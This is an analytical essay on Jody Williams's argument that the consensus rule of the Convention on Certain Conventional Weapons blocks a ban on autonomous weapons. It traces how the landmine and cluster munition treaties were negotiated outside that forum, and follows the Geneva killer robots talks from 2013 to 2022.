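# Jody Williams on the consensus rule in the Geneva weapons talks and her call to negotiate a killer robots treaty elsewhere

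## The CCW, its consensus rule and the landmine ban made outside it, 1992 to 2008

Jody Williams is an American campaigner who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition she had coordinated from its beginnings. In 2013 she helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, and governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Williams argues that the Geneva talks cannot end in a ban, because any one government can block a decision there, and that the governments that want a ban should negotiate it elsewhere. Her model is the 1997 landmine treaty, which willing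 governments wrote outside the CCW after the CCW had failed to ban landmines.

### How the CCW makes law

The CCW is the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a framework treaty. Its main text covers membership, amendment and withdrawal, and separate protocols contain the rules about particular weapons. The first three protocols, all from 1980, cover weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one in 2003 on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded munitions that fighting leaves behind.

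A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and may ignore the others. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and a state that dislikes it can stay out. A government therefore doesn't need to block a protocol to avoid being bound by it. Blocking it stops other states from getting the protocol too, which prevents the emergence of a standard against which they could judge that government's army.

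The United Nations status page for the convention lists 128 parties. They include all five permanent members of the Security Council, as Mary Wareham (2016), then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, noted in *Report on Activities*. Their membership is the forum's main attraction, and the convention's preamble stresses the wish to have "militarily significant States" join.

Any party may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General circulates the proposal, and if a majority of the parties (and at least eighteen) agree, he convenes a conference open to all states, which may adopt the text. In practice the process is slower. The parties often begin with informal meetings of experts and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to all of them. Wareham describes such a group as the established way of working on landmines, explosive remnants and cluster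 munitions. The group reports to the parties' annual meeting or to a Review Conference, held about every five years. There the parties decide whether to grant a negotiating mandate, a formal instruction to negotiate a text rather than just discuss the subject. Drafting and then adoption come after the mandate.

Under the consensus rule, one objection can stop the process at any of these points, so the group may never meet, or may meet for years without a mandate to negotiate. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), the UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman define consensus as the absence of objection. This differs from unanimity because a government may dislike a text and still let it pass. They credit the rule with bringing a wide range of states into the CCW, including militarily significant ones, but say it has made substantive progress difficult.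 They also write that governments in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. A count of the open objectors may therefore understate the opposition.

### A custom, not a clause

The word "consensus" does not appear in the convention. Article 8 provides that a conference shall adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", so the procedure depends on how delegates adopted the convention in 1980. According to Elvira Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, they adopted it without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote.

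The rules of procedure do not settle whether decisions require consensus. Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers the conference back to Article 8. Consensus is the parties' customary practice, which they have partly put in writing. According to United Nations records of the 2001 Review Conference, a committee recommended that the president affirm, with regard to rule 34, that the parties "have proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never voted.

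Rosert concludes that consensus is "more a UNCCW tradition than an explicit procedural requirement", and a legal opinion supports her conclusion. In 1995 the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised that a procedure that resulted from a failure to decide did not bind later conferences, and that the parties were free to choose another. Rosert proposes that the parties still aim for consensus but decide by a two-thirds vote when they cannot reach it.

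She seems to be right about the law, but it is much less clear how the parties would make the change. Rosert relies on rule 18, under which a majority of the parties makes a quorum, but a quorum sets how many states must be present, not how many must agree. Rule 51 lets a conference amend its rules "by a decision of the Conference", but the dispute is about how the conference takes decisions. A 2011 post on the arms-diplomacy blog Disarmament Insight considered a related question when a Review Conference was about to face two competing texts for a protocol. The writer thought it safe to assume that final adoption needed consensus, but left open whether the smaller decisions before it did.

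Williams is right that the CCW works by consensus in practice, but her premise is weaker as a claim about what the treaty requires. Since 1995, the governments that complain of the veto have had an arguable legal case for holding votes, but using it would mean a fight with the military powers whose membership they value.

### Landmines in the CCW, 1992 to 1996

The CCW's original mines protocol regulated landmines but did not ban them. In a foreword for the UN disarmament office, UNODA (2019), Williams wrote that it restricted their use only "where feasible" and put the needs of armies ahead of civilian lives and limbs. In her Nobel lecture of December 1997, the text of RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence*, she had objected that the protocol left commanders to judge, in the middle of a battle, whether the law applied.

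In *A Global Ban on Landmines*, Williams (1997) told the treaty's signing conference that the campaign against mines "came out of the field", from de-miners and people who fitted artificial limbs, who had recognised that treating the damage was not enough. In October 1992 six organisations launched the ICBL: Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, the Mines Advisory Group, Medico International and Handicap International. They demanded that governments stop using, making, trading and stockpiling antipersonnel mines.

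Their first chance to get it was the CCW's review. A Group of Governmental Experts met four times between February 1994 and January 1995, and the First Review Conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) shows that on 13 October the conference adopted, by consensus, a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind. The delegates ran out of time on mines, so they met again in Geneva from 15 to 19 January 1996 and from 22 April to 3 May. On the last day they adopted an amended mines protocol, also by consensus.

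The laser protocol shows that a consensus forum can ban a weapon, and this one did so within three weeks of opening. But no army depended on blinding lasers, while many had mines in the ground and in storage.

The amended mines protocol prohibited antipersonnel mines that detectors cannot find, and the transfer of such mines. It made mines that neither destroy nor deactivate themselves unlawful outside fenced, marked and monitored areas. It also set stricter duties to mark and record minefields, and required whoever laid one to clear or maintain it. Armies could still lay detectable mines that destroyed themselves, and could keep long-lived ones behind a fence. The protocol defined antipersonnel mines as those "primarily designed" to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so a government could argue that a mine with a second purpose was not covered.

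Williams judged in 2019 that the review had brought no meaningful change and, "in the view of many", had weakened the convention. Maslen and Herby, who were members of the Red Cross delegation to the later treaty talks, were less critical. They wrote in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that many people welcomed a number of the changes, though the result fell far short of the total ban that more than 40 states by then supported.

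The consensus rule kept a landmine ban out of reach in the CCW talks of 1995 and 1996, but so did a lack of support. By Williams's count, only 14 countries had declared for a ban by September 1995, when 44 parties met in Vienna, so a two-thirds vote on a ban would also have failed. Support had grown by May 1996, but some of the states at the Geneva session were observers outside the treaty, and the ban's supporters may not have had two-thirds of the 51 parties attending.

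### The Ottawa Process

During the spring session in Geneva, the ICBL asked governments that favoured a ban to identify themselves and meet separately as a bloc. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, recalled that the first meeting felt "very tentative" and that some campaigners feared the governments would take over the effort in order to undermine it. At the third meeting, on 3 May 1996, the day the Review Conference closed, Canada offered to host a strategy conference that autumn.

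That conference met in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, with 50 governments as full participants and 24 as observers. It produced the declaration and plan of action that the delegates expected. Then, in the closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return within about a year to sign a finished treaty. The campaigners cheered, but Williams said in her Nobel lecture that even the truly pro-ban governments "were horrified by the challenge", because Canada had stepped outside diplomatic procedure and taken them at their word. Their reaction is understandable, since according to Maslen and Herby, only about 50 governments had publicly supported a comprehensive ban, and many observers thought the amended CCW protocol was the strictest agreement possible at the time.

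The negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa Process, were a stand-alone process, meaning that willing states convened them outside any existing forum and chose their own rules. Canada led the talks with a core group that, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), included Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria wrote the draft treaty. Representatives of 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, and delegates from 121 countries discussed verification in Bonn in April.

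States twice decided their own level of participation by choosing whether to support a ban. To take full part in the Ottawa meeting, a government had to endorse a draft declaration in favour of one. In June 1997, 156 states attended a meeting in Brussels, and 97 signed a stronger declaration that committed them to a comprehensive ban and to signing the treaty before the end of the year. Only governments that supported this Brussels Declaration could vote at the final conference, which opened in Oslo on 1 September, while the others could observe. If consensus proved impossible, decisions would be made by a two-thirds majority.

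The ICBL was formally an observer at Oslo, like the Red Cross and the UN, but in practice it had far more freedom to take part than the CCW allowed. The 70 non-governmental organisations at the last Geneva session in 1996 were there to attend public meetings, and under the draft CCW rules for 2006 such organisations could speak in plenary only if the chair invited them and the meeting approved. Williams wrote in 1999 that campaigners at Oslo "were in the negotiations" and that their presence made it harder for governments to bargain the ban away. Human Rights Watch, a founder of the ICBL and so an interested witness, quotes an American negotiator who said much the same with distaste, calling the talks "a free for all".

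The new setting changed the treaty's definition of a mine. Austria's first draft copied the CCW wording, including the word "primarily". The Red Cross and the ICBL pressed for the word's removal, and the most active governments came to agree. The second draft, of March 1997, dropped it in exchange for an explicit exemption for anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices. At Oslo the United States asked for an exception for antipersonnel mines packed into mixed weapons systems and another that would have covered Korea. The other delegations refused both. The United States withdrew, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997.

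Within weeks, Williams said in her Nobel lecture that the treaty had not been "held hostage to rule by consensus", which would inevitably have gutted it. The American proposals give a fair idea of how it would have been weakened. Yet the two-thirds rule at Oslo, as Human Rights Watch notes, "was never put to the test". The possibility of a vote must have weakened the bargaining position of any government holding out for an exception, but most opponents had already lost their say under the Brussels Declaration. Because the voting rule and the declaration both applied at Oslo, the negotiations there cannot show how well either would have worked alone.

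On 3 and 4 December 1997, 121 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. (Williams's 2019 foreword gives the number as 122, but her lecture a week after the signing gives 121, as do Maslen and Herby.) The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and gives each party four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its mined land. In her lecture, Williams regretted that the treaty exempted anti-handling devices, let states keep some mines for training and did not directly bind armed groups.

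The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the landmine ban, and their absence is the standing objection to negotiating outside the CCW. Rosert counts the treaty as a major success but warns that states are more likely to comply with rules they have all agreed to, and that opponents of arms control soften their positions when they have to keep listening to its supporters. Williams answers in the UNODA foreword that the ban led powers that never signed it to stop exports, destroy stocks and avoid using mines in conflict. By 2019 the treaty had 164 parties, and Williams wrote that only two governments had used antipersonnel mines in recent years, though it is harder to establish how much of this restraint came from the treaty.

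### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2008

The second case, cluster munitions, closely resembled the first. These are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area, and those that fail to go off lie there like mines. The CCW's 2003 protocol dealt with clearing up after a war but did not restrict the weapon itself. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon, some governments asked the CCW's Third Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate a protocol on them. Several others opposed the proposal, which was enough to defeat it under the consensus rule, so this time the process ended before any drafting had begun.

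On the conference's last day, Norway announced that it would start its own talks, which became the Oslo Process. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed a declaration setting a deadline of the end of 2008 for a treaty. Further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington worked on the text, and only governments that endorsed a second declaration, at Wellington, could take full part in the final round in Dublin. The rules again allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, but again no vote was needed, and the 107 states in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation on 30 May 2008. The United States, Russia and China again stayed away.

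After governments in Dublin agreed to ban cluster munitions, it was harder to argue that the landmine treaty had been luck, as many people had supposed, according to a Human Rights Watch (2011) statement to the treaty's members. The CCW still contributed something to both bans. Wareham calls it a "useful incubator". Its meetings brought the governments and the campaigners together, and Austria's first landmine draft drew on what delegates had negotiated there. The CCW's parties later tried to produce their own cluster munitions protocol, but the talks failed in November 2011.

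## Williams at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2018

In April 2013, seventeen months after the CCW's talks on cluster munitions collapsed, Williams helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which soon took its cause to the same forum. She said in the campaign's launch statement (2013) that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line".

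On 15 November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed without opposition to discuss autonomous weapons the following year. According to its release *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014), the campaign would have accepted talks in any forum but welcomed this one. It pointed out that the CCW had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them.

### From "a good place to start" to a demand for a mandate

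The first meeting, held over four days in May 2014, was informal, so delegates could discuss the weapons but not decide anything about them. Just before it began, Williams called talking "a good place to start" but said a ban was urgent. She then read the delegates a statement from fellow Nobel peace laureates endorsing one. Five states backed a ban there: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. That June, Williams wrote about the talks in a *Foreign Policy* article, which the campaign reprinted in *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014). She complained that all 18 invited experts were men, but she did not mention the consensus rule.

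By the second meeting, in April 2015, she was less patient. Nations should "move from talking about this challenge to taking action on it", she said in the campaign's *Time to Move From Talk to Action on Killer Robots* (2015). Two days later, in an editorial for the delegates, *Killer robots are not "inevitable"* (2015), she called the claim that it was "premature" to go beyond informal talks "another diversionary tactic". But she also wrote that the CCW did not have to settle for "the lowest common denominator" and could lead as it had on blinding lasers. She was still publicly asking the CCW for a ban, though an editorial written for diplomats may not show how much hope she really had.

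Her colleagues at Human Rights Watch asked that week for a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, a decision at the end of that year to start negotiating, and a finished protocol one or two years later. The group would need three to four weeks of meetings, because the CCW had made progress only in years when it gave a subject that much time. They also implored the delegates, "don't go slow and don't aim low".

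Williams made much the same demand in her October 2015 *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate*. She said that nine days of talks in two years had come "stunningly fast" by diplomatic standards, but that more "unfocussed, 'informal' discussions" would not produce meaningful results. She wanted a formal mandate that gave the talks more time and made a ban their eventual goal. She added that the states leading the development of the weapons did not want to change the length or focus of the talks.

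On 13 November 2015 the parties agreed to another week of informal talks. The only change, the campaign reported in *More talks in 2016 but little ambition* (2015), was that the experts could now agree "by consensus" on recommendations for the Review Conference of December 2016. The campaign called this the CCW's usual "go slow and aim low" approach. The same day, the United Kingdom objected to campaigners sitting in on an informal consultation. No other state supported the objection, but the chair asked the campaigners to leave.

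### The Firstpost interview of April 2016

Ninety-four states attended the third meeting, from 11 to 15 April 2016. Williams spoke on the second morning. The United Nations' log of the *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016) records a statement of just over six minutes by the Nobel Women's Initiative, the group of women laureates that she chairs. The log does not name the speaker, but Williams was the only delegate the campaign listed for that organisation. Wareham noted that copies of the chair's draft recommendations were already circulating in the room while the campaigners spoke.

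In an interview that week with the Indian news site Firstpost, published as *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'* (Mitra, 2016), Williams said she had told the delegates in her speech that the "obfuscation and confusion" in the talks was purposeful. The interview is her fullest statement of the case from these years, and her answers fit together as an argument.

Williams argued that the consensus rule protected states that were developing autonomous weapons, or had what she called precursors to them, and wanted no limits on their work. The other states did not have the technology. She said consensus "really means dictatorship by one" and found it "appalling" that one country could hold the others hostage. The developers could avoid an open veto by keeping the talks going and making sure that little came of them. She described the motto of some governments as "Go slow and aim low",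 a phrase already in use among her colleagues. Williams put more weight on intent, saying that these governments were doing it "purposely".

The dispute over definitions was her main example. Delegates had said for three years that the subject was too complex and that they did not know what they were talking about. Williams called these objections "ploys", because negotiators settle the final definition of a weapon only at the end of negotiations. She thought a working definition could rest on whether a human decides to fire. A drone may fly itself, but a human still controls the weapon if someone watching a screen chooses to push the button.

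Her view of how treaties get their definitions has good support. Gro Nystuen, an invited expert, told the same meeting that negotiators usually agree on them late, and the landmine treaty's drafters were still changing theirs in 1997. The charge of bad faith is harder to prove, though it fits the United Kingdom fairly well. The British delegation defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could understand a commander's "higher level intent", which no existing machine could do, and then argued that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the campaign, suspected the same motive. Acheson (2016) wrote in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* that some states chose definitions so futuristic that they would never affect a weapon those states might want to build.

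The charge fits the United States less well. Michael Meier, its delegate, said in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) that the talks did not yet need a definition, but he insisted that existing defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis were outside the subject. Williams had told Mitra that governments denied the existence of autonomous weapons partly to keep such systems out of a treaty. Meier's speech supports her account of that motive, though he was open about wanting to exclude them.

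Williams drew the rest of her argument from experience. The landmine and cluster munition bans succeeded, she said, "because it wasn't done in here". The CCW's review had made no progress, whereas her landmine campaign had its treaty within five years. "All a treaty is, is a contract", she said, and with a big enough house she could invite the countries of the world to negotiate one in her living room. The move out of the CCW had horrified opponents of the landmine ban because they lost control of the talks.

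Williams is right that willing states can make a treaty anywhere, but it would bind only the states that joined it. She named the United States, Israel, Russia and China as countries that liked the idea of killer robots, and none of them was likely to join separate talks. By her own account, most of the states that would join did not have the technology. Many governments that signed the landmine treaty had to destroy their own stocks of mines, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons without the developers would at first consist largely of promises by states with nothing to give up. It might still discourage those states from buying such weapons later. Williams also worried about such purchases, because she expected autonomous weapons to spread as armed drones had.

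In the interview, Williams described all the problems with the CCW that she would later cite in arguing for leaving it, but she did not yet call for leaving. She was "guardedly optimistic" that the Review Conference would set up a group of experts. She said "I don't know what we will do" if it settled for another year of informal talks.

### Why the campaign stayed

The campaign's official position was more favourable to the CCW than Williams's remarks. In her report on the April meeting, Wareham wrote that the process could still lead to a protocol banning the weapons, and that the campaign supported continued talks, "but not at any cost". The campaign wanted to avoid a long process with a weak result. If the Review Conference failed to advance the work substantially, one option was to start again in another forum.

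Wareham also valued the CCW as an "incubator" for bans that governments completed elsewhere. Williams similarly told Mitra that even if the talks did not lead to what the campaign wanted, they were organising countries and getting them to speak about weapons they would not otherwise have discussed. The number of states that wanted a ban rose from five in 2014 to 14 by the end of the April meeting, which gives her view some support.

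So the campaigners had two reasons to stay in the CCW. It might produce a protocol, and if it did not, its failure might persuade some government to lead the others out, as Canada and Norway had done. The plan's weakness was that talks can go on for years without clearly failing. Few of the campaign's allies wanted to leave in 2016, although Mexico told the April meeting that negotiations "should not necessarily be done through CCW". In August, Human Rights Watch (2016) still wanted the ban to take the form of a CCW protocol. In December, Williams spoke at a campaign event, *The Way Forward* (2016), advertised as a discussion of how to get a ban, "including via" the CCW.

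### The formal talks and the outcomes of 2018

On 16 December 2016 the Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts that Williams had hoped for, which was just enough to keep the campaign in Geneva. Russia had called formal talks premature but, as Abramson (2017) reported in *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban*, did not block them. The group was to work on a definition of the weapons and on how existing law applied to them, but it had no mandate to negotiate. In *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016), the campaign called the two weeks of meetings planned for 2017 "the bare minimum". By then 19 states supported a ban.

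The group met for only one of those two weeks. The parties had tied the date of the first session to the UN's finances, and the talks did not open until November 2017. As they closed, the chair, Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, tried to calm critics of the slow pace by telling them, "Robots are not taking over the world", according to the news report *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017).

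At the next session, in April 2018, the number of states calling for a ban rose to 26, as Austria, China and others joined. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly refused to start negotiating new law. France and Germany instead proposed a nonbinding political declaration.

When the delegates returned on 27 August, the campaign asked them in *Negotiate a Ban Treaty to Retain Human Control Over Force* (2018) to recommend a negotiating mandate, so that the CCW could complete a new protocol by the end of 2019. More than two years before, Williams had told Mitra that the earlier bans succeeded because governments left the forum. In the campaign's release, she asked governments to start negotiating a treaty but did not say where. At a news conference that day, which Keaten (2018) covered in *Experts assemble for UN-hosted meeting on 'killer robots'*, she cited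 the 26 states and said logic would dictate "a mandate toward negotiating a binding instrument", though the 26 could not secure one by themselves under the consensus rule.

The meeting ended before dawn on Saturday, 1 September, with ten "possible guiding principles". One was that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Gill was satisfied. In *Group: US, Russia Block Consensus at 'Killer Robots' Meeting* (2018), Wareham told Voice of America that the delegates had "kicked the can down the road". She blamed the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea, joined unexpectedly by Australia. She said that in the CCW a small minority or "even a single one can hold back the desires of the majority", a point close to Williams's "dictatorship by one".

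The annual meeting of the parties, to which the campaign had addressed its request, ended five minutes before midnight on 23 November. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over weapons. The campaign's account, which the Future of Life Institute republished as *Handful of Countries* (2018), lists Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States as unable to support a new treaty through the CCW or any other process. All 88 states present were willing to keep talking, though Russia alone pressed for less time and got the 2019 talks cut from ten days to seven. Wareham now spoke openly of "another route" to a treaty. The campaign against killer robots had by then lasted longer than the five years Williams's landmine campaign took to win a treaty, and the CCW had still not agreed to negotiate one.

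### The veto and the disagreement behind it

Williams blamed both the consensus rule and the bad faith of the states that used it. In a later article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, *PART II: Killer Robots*, she ranked consensus first and the "diversionary arguments" second. The record to 2018 supports part of her account.

Under the consensus rule, states still managed to start the talks, renew them and create the expert group, even though Russia thought it was too early for the group. China said it was not satisfied with the recommendations of April 2016 but could live with them. However, each reluctant state could weaken the text until it was harmless. The chair of the April meeting, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, needed four drafts. The mandate in the final draft could fairly be described as "aim low", since it provided that states "may decide to establish"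 a group to explore "possible recommendations on options".

"Dictatorship by one" fits the way Russia cut three days from the 2019 talks, but more states opposed the treaty itself. The campaign listed seven governments that resisted negotiations or binding language during 2018, and there were probably more if Ebo and Prizeman are right that governments hide behind an open objector. Voting would not have produced a ban either. With 88 states present in November, a two-thirds majority would have been 59, and only 28 states had called for a ban. A vote on a mandate to negotiate some kind of binding rule might have gone differently. The campaign, which was not neutral, said that most of the participating states thought the law needed strengthening. A majority can fall short of two-thirds, but the veto may well have decided the outcome on this narrower question.

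Some of the disagreement was also real. The United States argued that autonomy could make weapons more precise and spare civilians, and Israel saw possible humanitarian advantages. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the April 2016 meeting that it made little sense to ban weapons based on current technology, which might improve (*Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting*, 2016). Williams replied to Mitra that better machines would not solve the problem. She said each army would keep its programming secret, so nobody could predict what two swarms of armed aircraft would do when they met. In any case, she thought it immoral to let a machine decide to kill.

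Switzerland and the Netherlands also had doubts about a ban, but neither was an obvious developer protecting a weapons programme, and it is hard to see either as part of a plan to stall the talks. Switzerland called a ban premature. The Netherlands opposed deploying weapons without meaningful human control, but it thought existing law was sufficient and would not support a moratorium.

The case for keeping the talks in the CCW is that the most advanced weapons producers attend them. Meier told the delegates in 2016 that the United States was "very supportive" of the discussions there and saw "good, incremental progress". He wanted governments to keep improving their understanding "rather than trying to decide possible outcomes", and offered a non-binding document on how to review new weapons. To Williams this must have sounded slow and unambitious. But some of her allies also valued the producers'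 attendance. Thomas Nash of Article 36, a British member of the campaign, said in the group's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons* (2016) that it was "quite significant" for a body with all the most advanced weapons producers to be holding a third round of talks. Those producers can safely take part because nobody can outvote them. Defenders of consensus can say that a modest rule the producers accept would protect more people than a strict one they ignore. After five years of meetings, though, the producers had accepted only a list of possible principles.

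The blinding lasers protocol is the best evidence that a consensus forum can go further than this. Human Rights Watch wanted the new protocol to follow its example, Costa Rica cited it in April 2016, and Williams had cited it a year earlier. She left it out of the Firstpost interview, where she described the Review Conference that produced it only as a failure on landmines. The protocol is an exception to her claim, but a limited one. No army relied on the lasers, and they were a single kind of device, whereas many kinds of weapon can be given autonomy. When the first talks opened in 2014, the campaign already counted six countries using robotic systems with some degree of autonomy.

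## The call to negotiate elsewhere, 2019 to 2022

In November 2018, the CCW's parties again declined to open negotiations. The campaign then needed a government to lead talks on a killer robots treaty outside the CCW, as Canada had done for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions, and it turned first to Germany.

### The search for a lead country

Germany had belonged to the core group behind the landmine treaty, and its governing parties had promised in coalition agreements in 2013 and 2018 to work for a ban on killer robots. Its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, had also called for a ban. But Wareham noted in a report on the campaign's March 2019 meeting in Berlin that German diplomats were proposing a non-binding political declaration, hoping to win over the major powers. The week before the meeting, in a release by Human Rights Watch (2019), she had asked Germany to launch treaty negotiations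 itself. In Berlin, Williams told reporters "You cannot lead from the rear", according to Reuters' *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'* (2019). The campaigners believed that other countries would follow Germany's lead, but Germany did not take the role.

The Berlin agenda lists Williams as a speaker on "International pathways to a ban treaty". Wareham's report does not include what Williams said, and her remarks to the press do not make clear whether she wanted Germany to lead inside or outside the CCW. Voice of America reported that when the Geneva talks resumed a few days later, the campaign warned that a UN treaty looked increasingly unlikely.

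On 21 October 2019 Williams and Wareham held a press conference at UN headquarters in New York, where they had come to meet diplomats from the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The UN (2019) record lists Austria's mission and the campaign as sponsors. Wareham told reporters that Russia and the United States had been "the key problems" at the August session in Geneva. She said that most countries wanted to move forward but that the CCW worked by consensus, according to Military Times' *Nobel laureate wants to kill off killer robots* (2019), an Associated Press report. She said the General Assembly could instead start negotiations by passing a resolution, or one country could begin a process by itself, as Canada and Norway had.

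Williams added that countries needed to form "a core group willing to take on the big guys". In 2016 she had not known what the campaign would do if the Geneva talks stalled, and this was a partial answer. The term "core group" comes from the landmine talks, but it fits either of Wareham's routes, since a similar group had guided the nuclear weapons ban that a General Assembly conference negotiated in 2017.

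### "Outside of the UN"

Williams explained her position at more length in *Killer Robots*, her article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. The article is undated, but she probably finished it before the Review Conference of December 2021, because the latest events in it are from 2019 and she described the CCW as a forum that might still change course.

Williams wrote that consensus "will never lead to dealing with autonomous weapons in any meaningful way", a harsher judgement than the one she had given in 2016. She expected an arms race in robotic weapons to follow. She also worried that police forces and border guards would use such weapons against protesters. A CCW protocol would not have covered that use, because the convention applies only to armed conflict, but Williams did not give this as a reason to leave the CCW.

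Williams thought governments could act alone in the meantime. States had declared moratoriums on other weapons while they discussed them, and some had passed national bans that built momentum for the later treaties. In April 2019 the European Parliament had already barred the EU's defence fund from paying for killer robots. A government can take such steps without anyone's consent, and they help to identify the states that would join a separate negotiation. They are less useful against the states that are building the weapons, which had no reason to declare a moratorium. A state without a weapons programme gives up little by declaring one.

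Williams concluded that the treaty would "end up being negotiated outside of the UN" unless the CCW changed course dramatically. She attributed the stronger view, that the CCW "has run its course" and states should leave it now, to the ban's proponents. She was plainly one of them, but she did not ask any particular government to call a conference.

"Outside of the UN" also goes further than "outside the CCW". A conference convened by the General Assembly would escape the CCW's consensus rule, but it would still be a UN conference, open to every member state, including those that want no treaty. The organisers of a stand-alone process can reserve full participation for governments that have endorsed its aim, as happened in the landmine and cluster munition talks. Campaigners also have more freedom in a stand-alone process. At the 2017 UN nuclear talks they could attend the open sessions,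 but Human Rights Watch pointed out that delegates finished the text in meetings that excluded them. Some governments, however, think a treaty from a UN conference has more authority.

Even the stand-alone treaties had some ties to the UN. UN agencies advised the negotiators, and the Secretary-General, as depositary of both treaties, handles withdrawals and amendments and convenes the members' meetings.

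### The Review Conference of December 2021

The CCW could have changed course at its Sixth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021. Prospects were poor because the Group of Governmental Experts had failed the week before to agree on any recommendations. At the conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states, spoke of an "urgent need" for a legally binding instrument. Austria, the Holy See, New Zealand and South Africa called for negotiations. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol. The computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the United States preferred a "non-binding code of conduct".

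The parties told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". On the last day, Switzerland and 15 other states objected that repeating earlier discussions did not do justice to the work already done. They asked governments to invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom". Switzerland had called a ban premature in 2016, so impatience with the rule had spread beyond the campaign's usual allies.

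The consensus rule probably mattered more in 2021 than in 2018, when only 28 states had called for a ban. By November 2022, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 states that considered a new treaty necessary, though not all of them wanted a complete ban. A two-thirds majority of the CCW's 126 parties would have been 84, but many parties do not attend the meetings. A mandate to negotiate might well have passed if the 2021 conference had held a vote.

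Williams's phrase "dictatorship by one" fits the next session even better. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions, and Russia refused to adopt the agenda. The group spent two of its five days on procedure and the other three in closed informal talks. In July, Russia and India tried to stop a non-governmental organisation from commenting on the draft report. Many states, including the United States, defended the speaker, and the chair let the organisation continue. The group could recommend only that its mandate be extended.

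The political scientist Charli Carpenter saw the failure of 2021 as good news for the campaigners. In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, she argued that they had always used the CCW to recruit friendly governments, not to convert the opponents, and that a visible failure there would discredit the states that caused it. She was puzzled that the campaign had stayed through two failed Review Conferences, when the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had each left after one. Carpenter was certain that governments would meet about a treaty within five years, and that the next meeting would not be in Geneva, but they met there again by March 2022. She had, however, identified what the campaign still needed, which was a state with enough commitment and money to host the talks.

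### Human Rights Watch's plan

In November 2022 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *An Agenda for Action*, a plan for negotiating a treaty outside the Geneva talks. Williams's colleague Bonnie Docherty wrote it with a team of students, and Wareham, another colleague, was one of its editors. *An Agenda for Action* examines the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear weapons bans and identifies four conditions for success.

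- **A common purpose.** Every government at the table should already want new law.
- **Voting.** A majority should be able to decide both procedure and substance.
- **A deadline.** The three earlier treaties took between seven and 15 months from the start of the process to adoption.
- **Inclusion.** Small states, UN agencies, survivors and campaigners should all take part.

The evidence for voting comes mainly from the 2017 talks on a nuclear weapons ban. Delegates never used the two-thirds rule in the landmine and cluster munition negotiations. In the nuclear talks, the Netherlands challenged the final text, and the conference adopted the treaty with one vote against and one abstention. Under consensus, the Dutch objection would have blocked it. But every nuclear-armed state had stayed away, so the vote did not bring any of them closer to joining the treaty.

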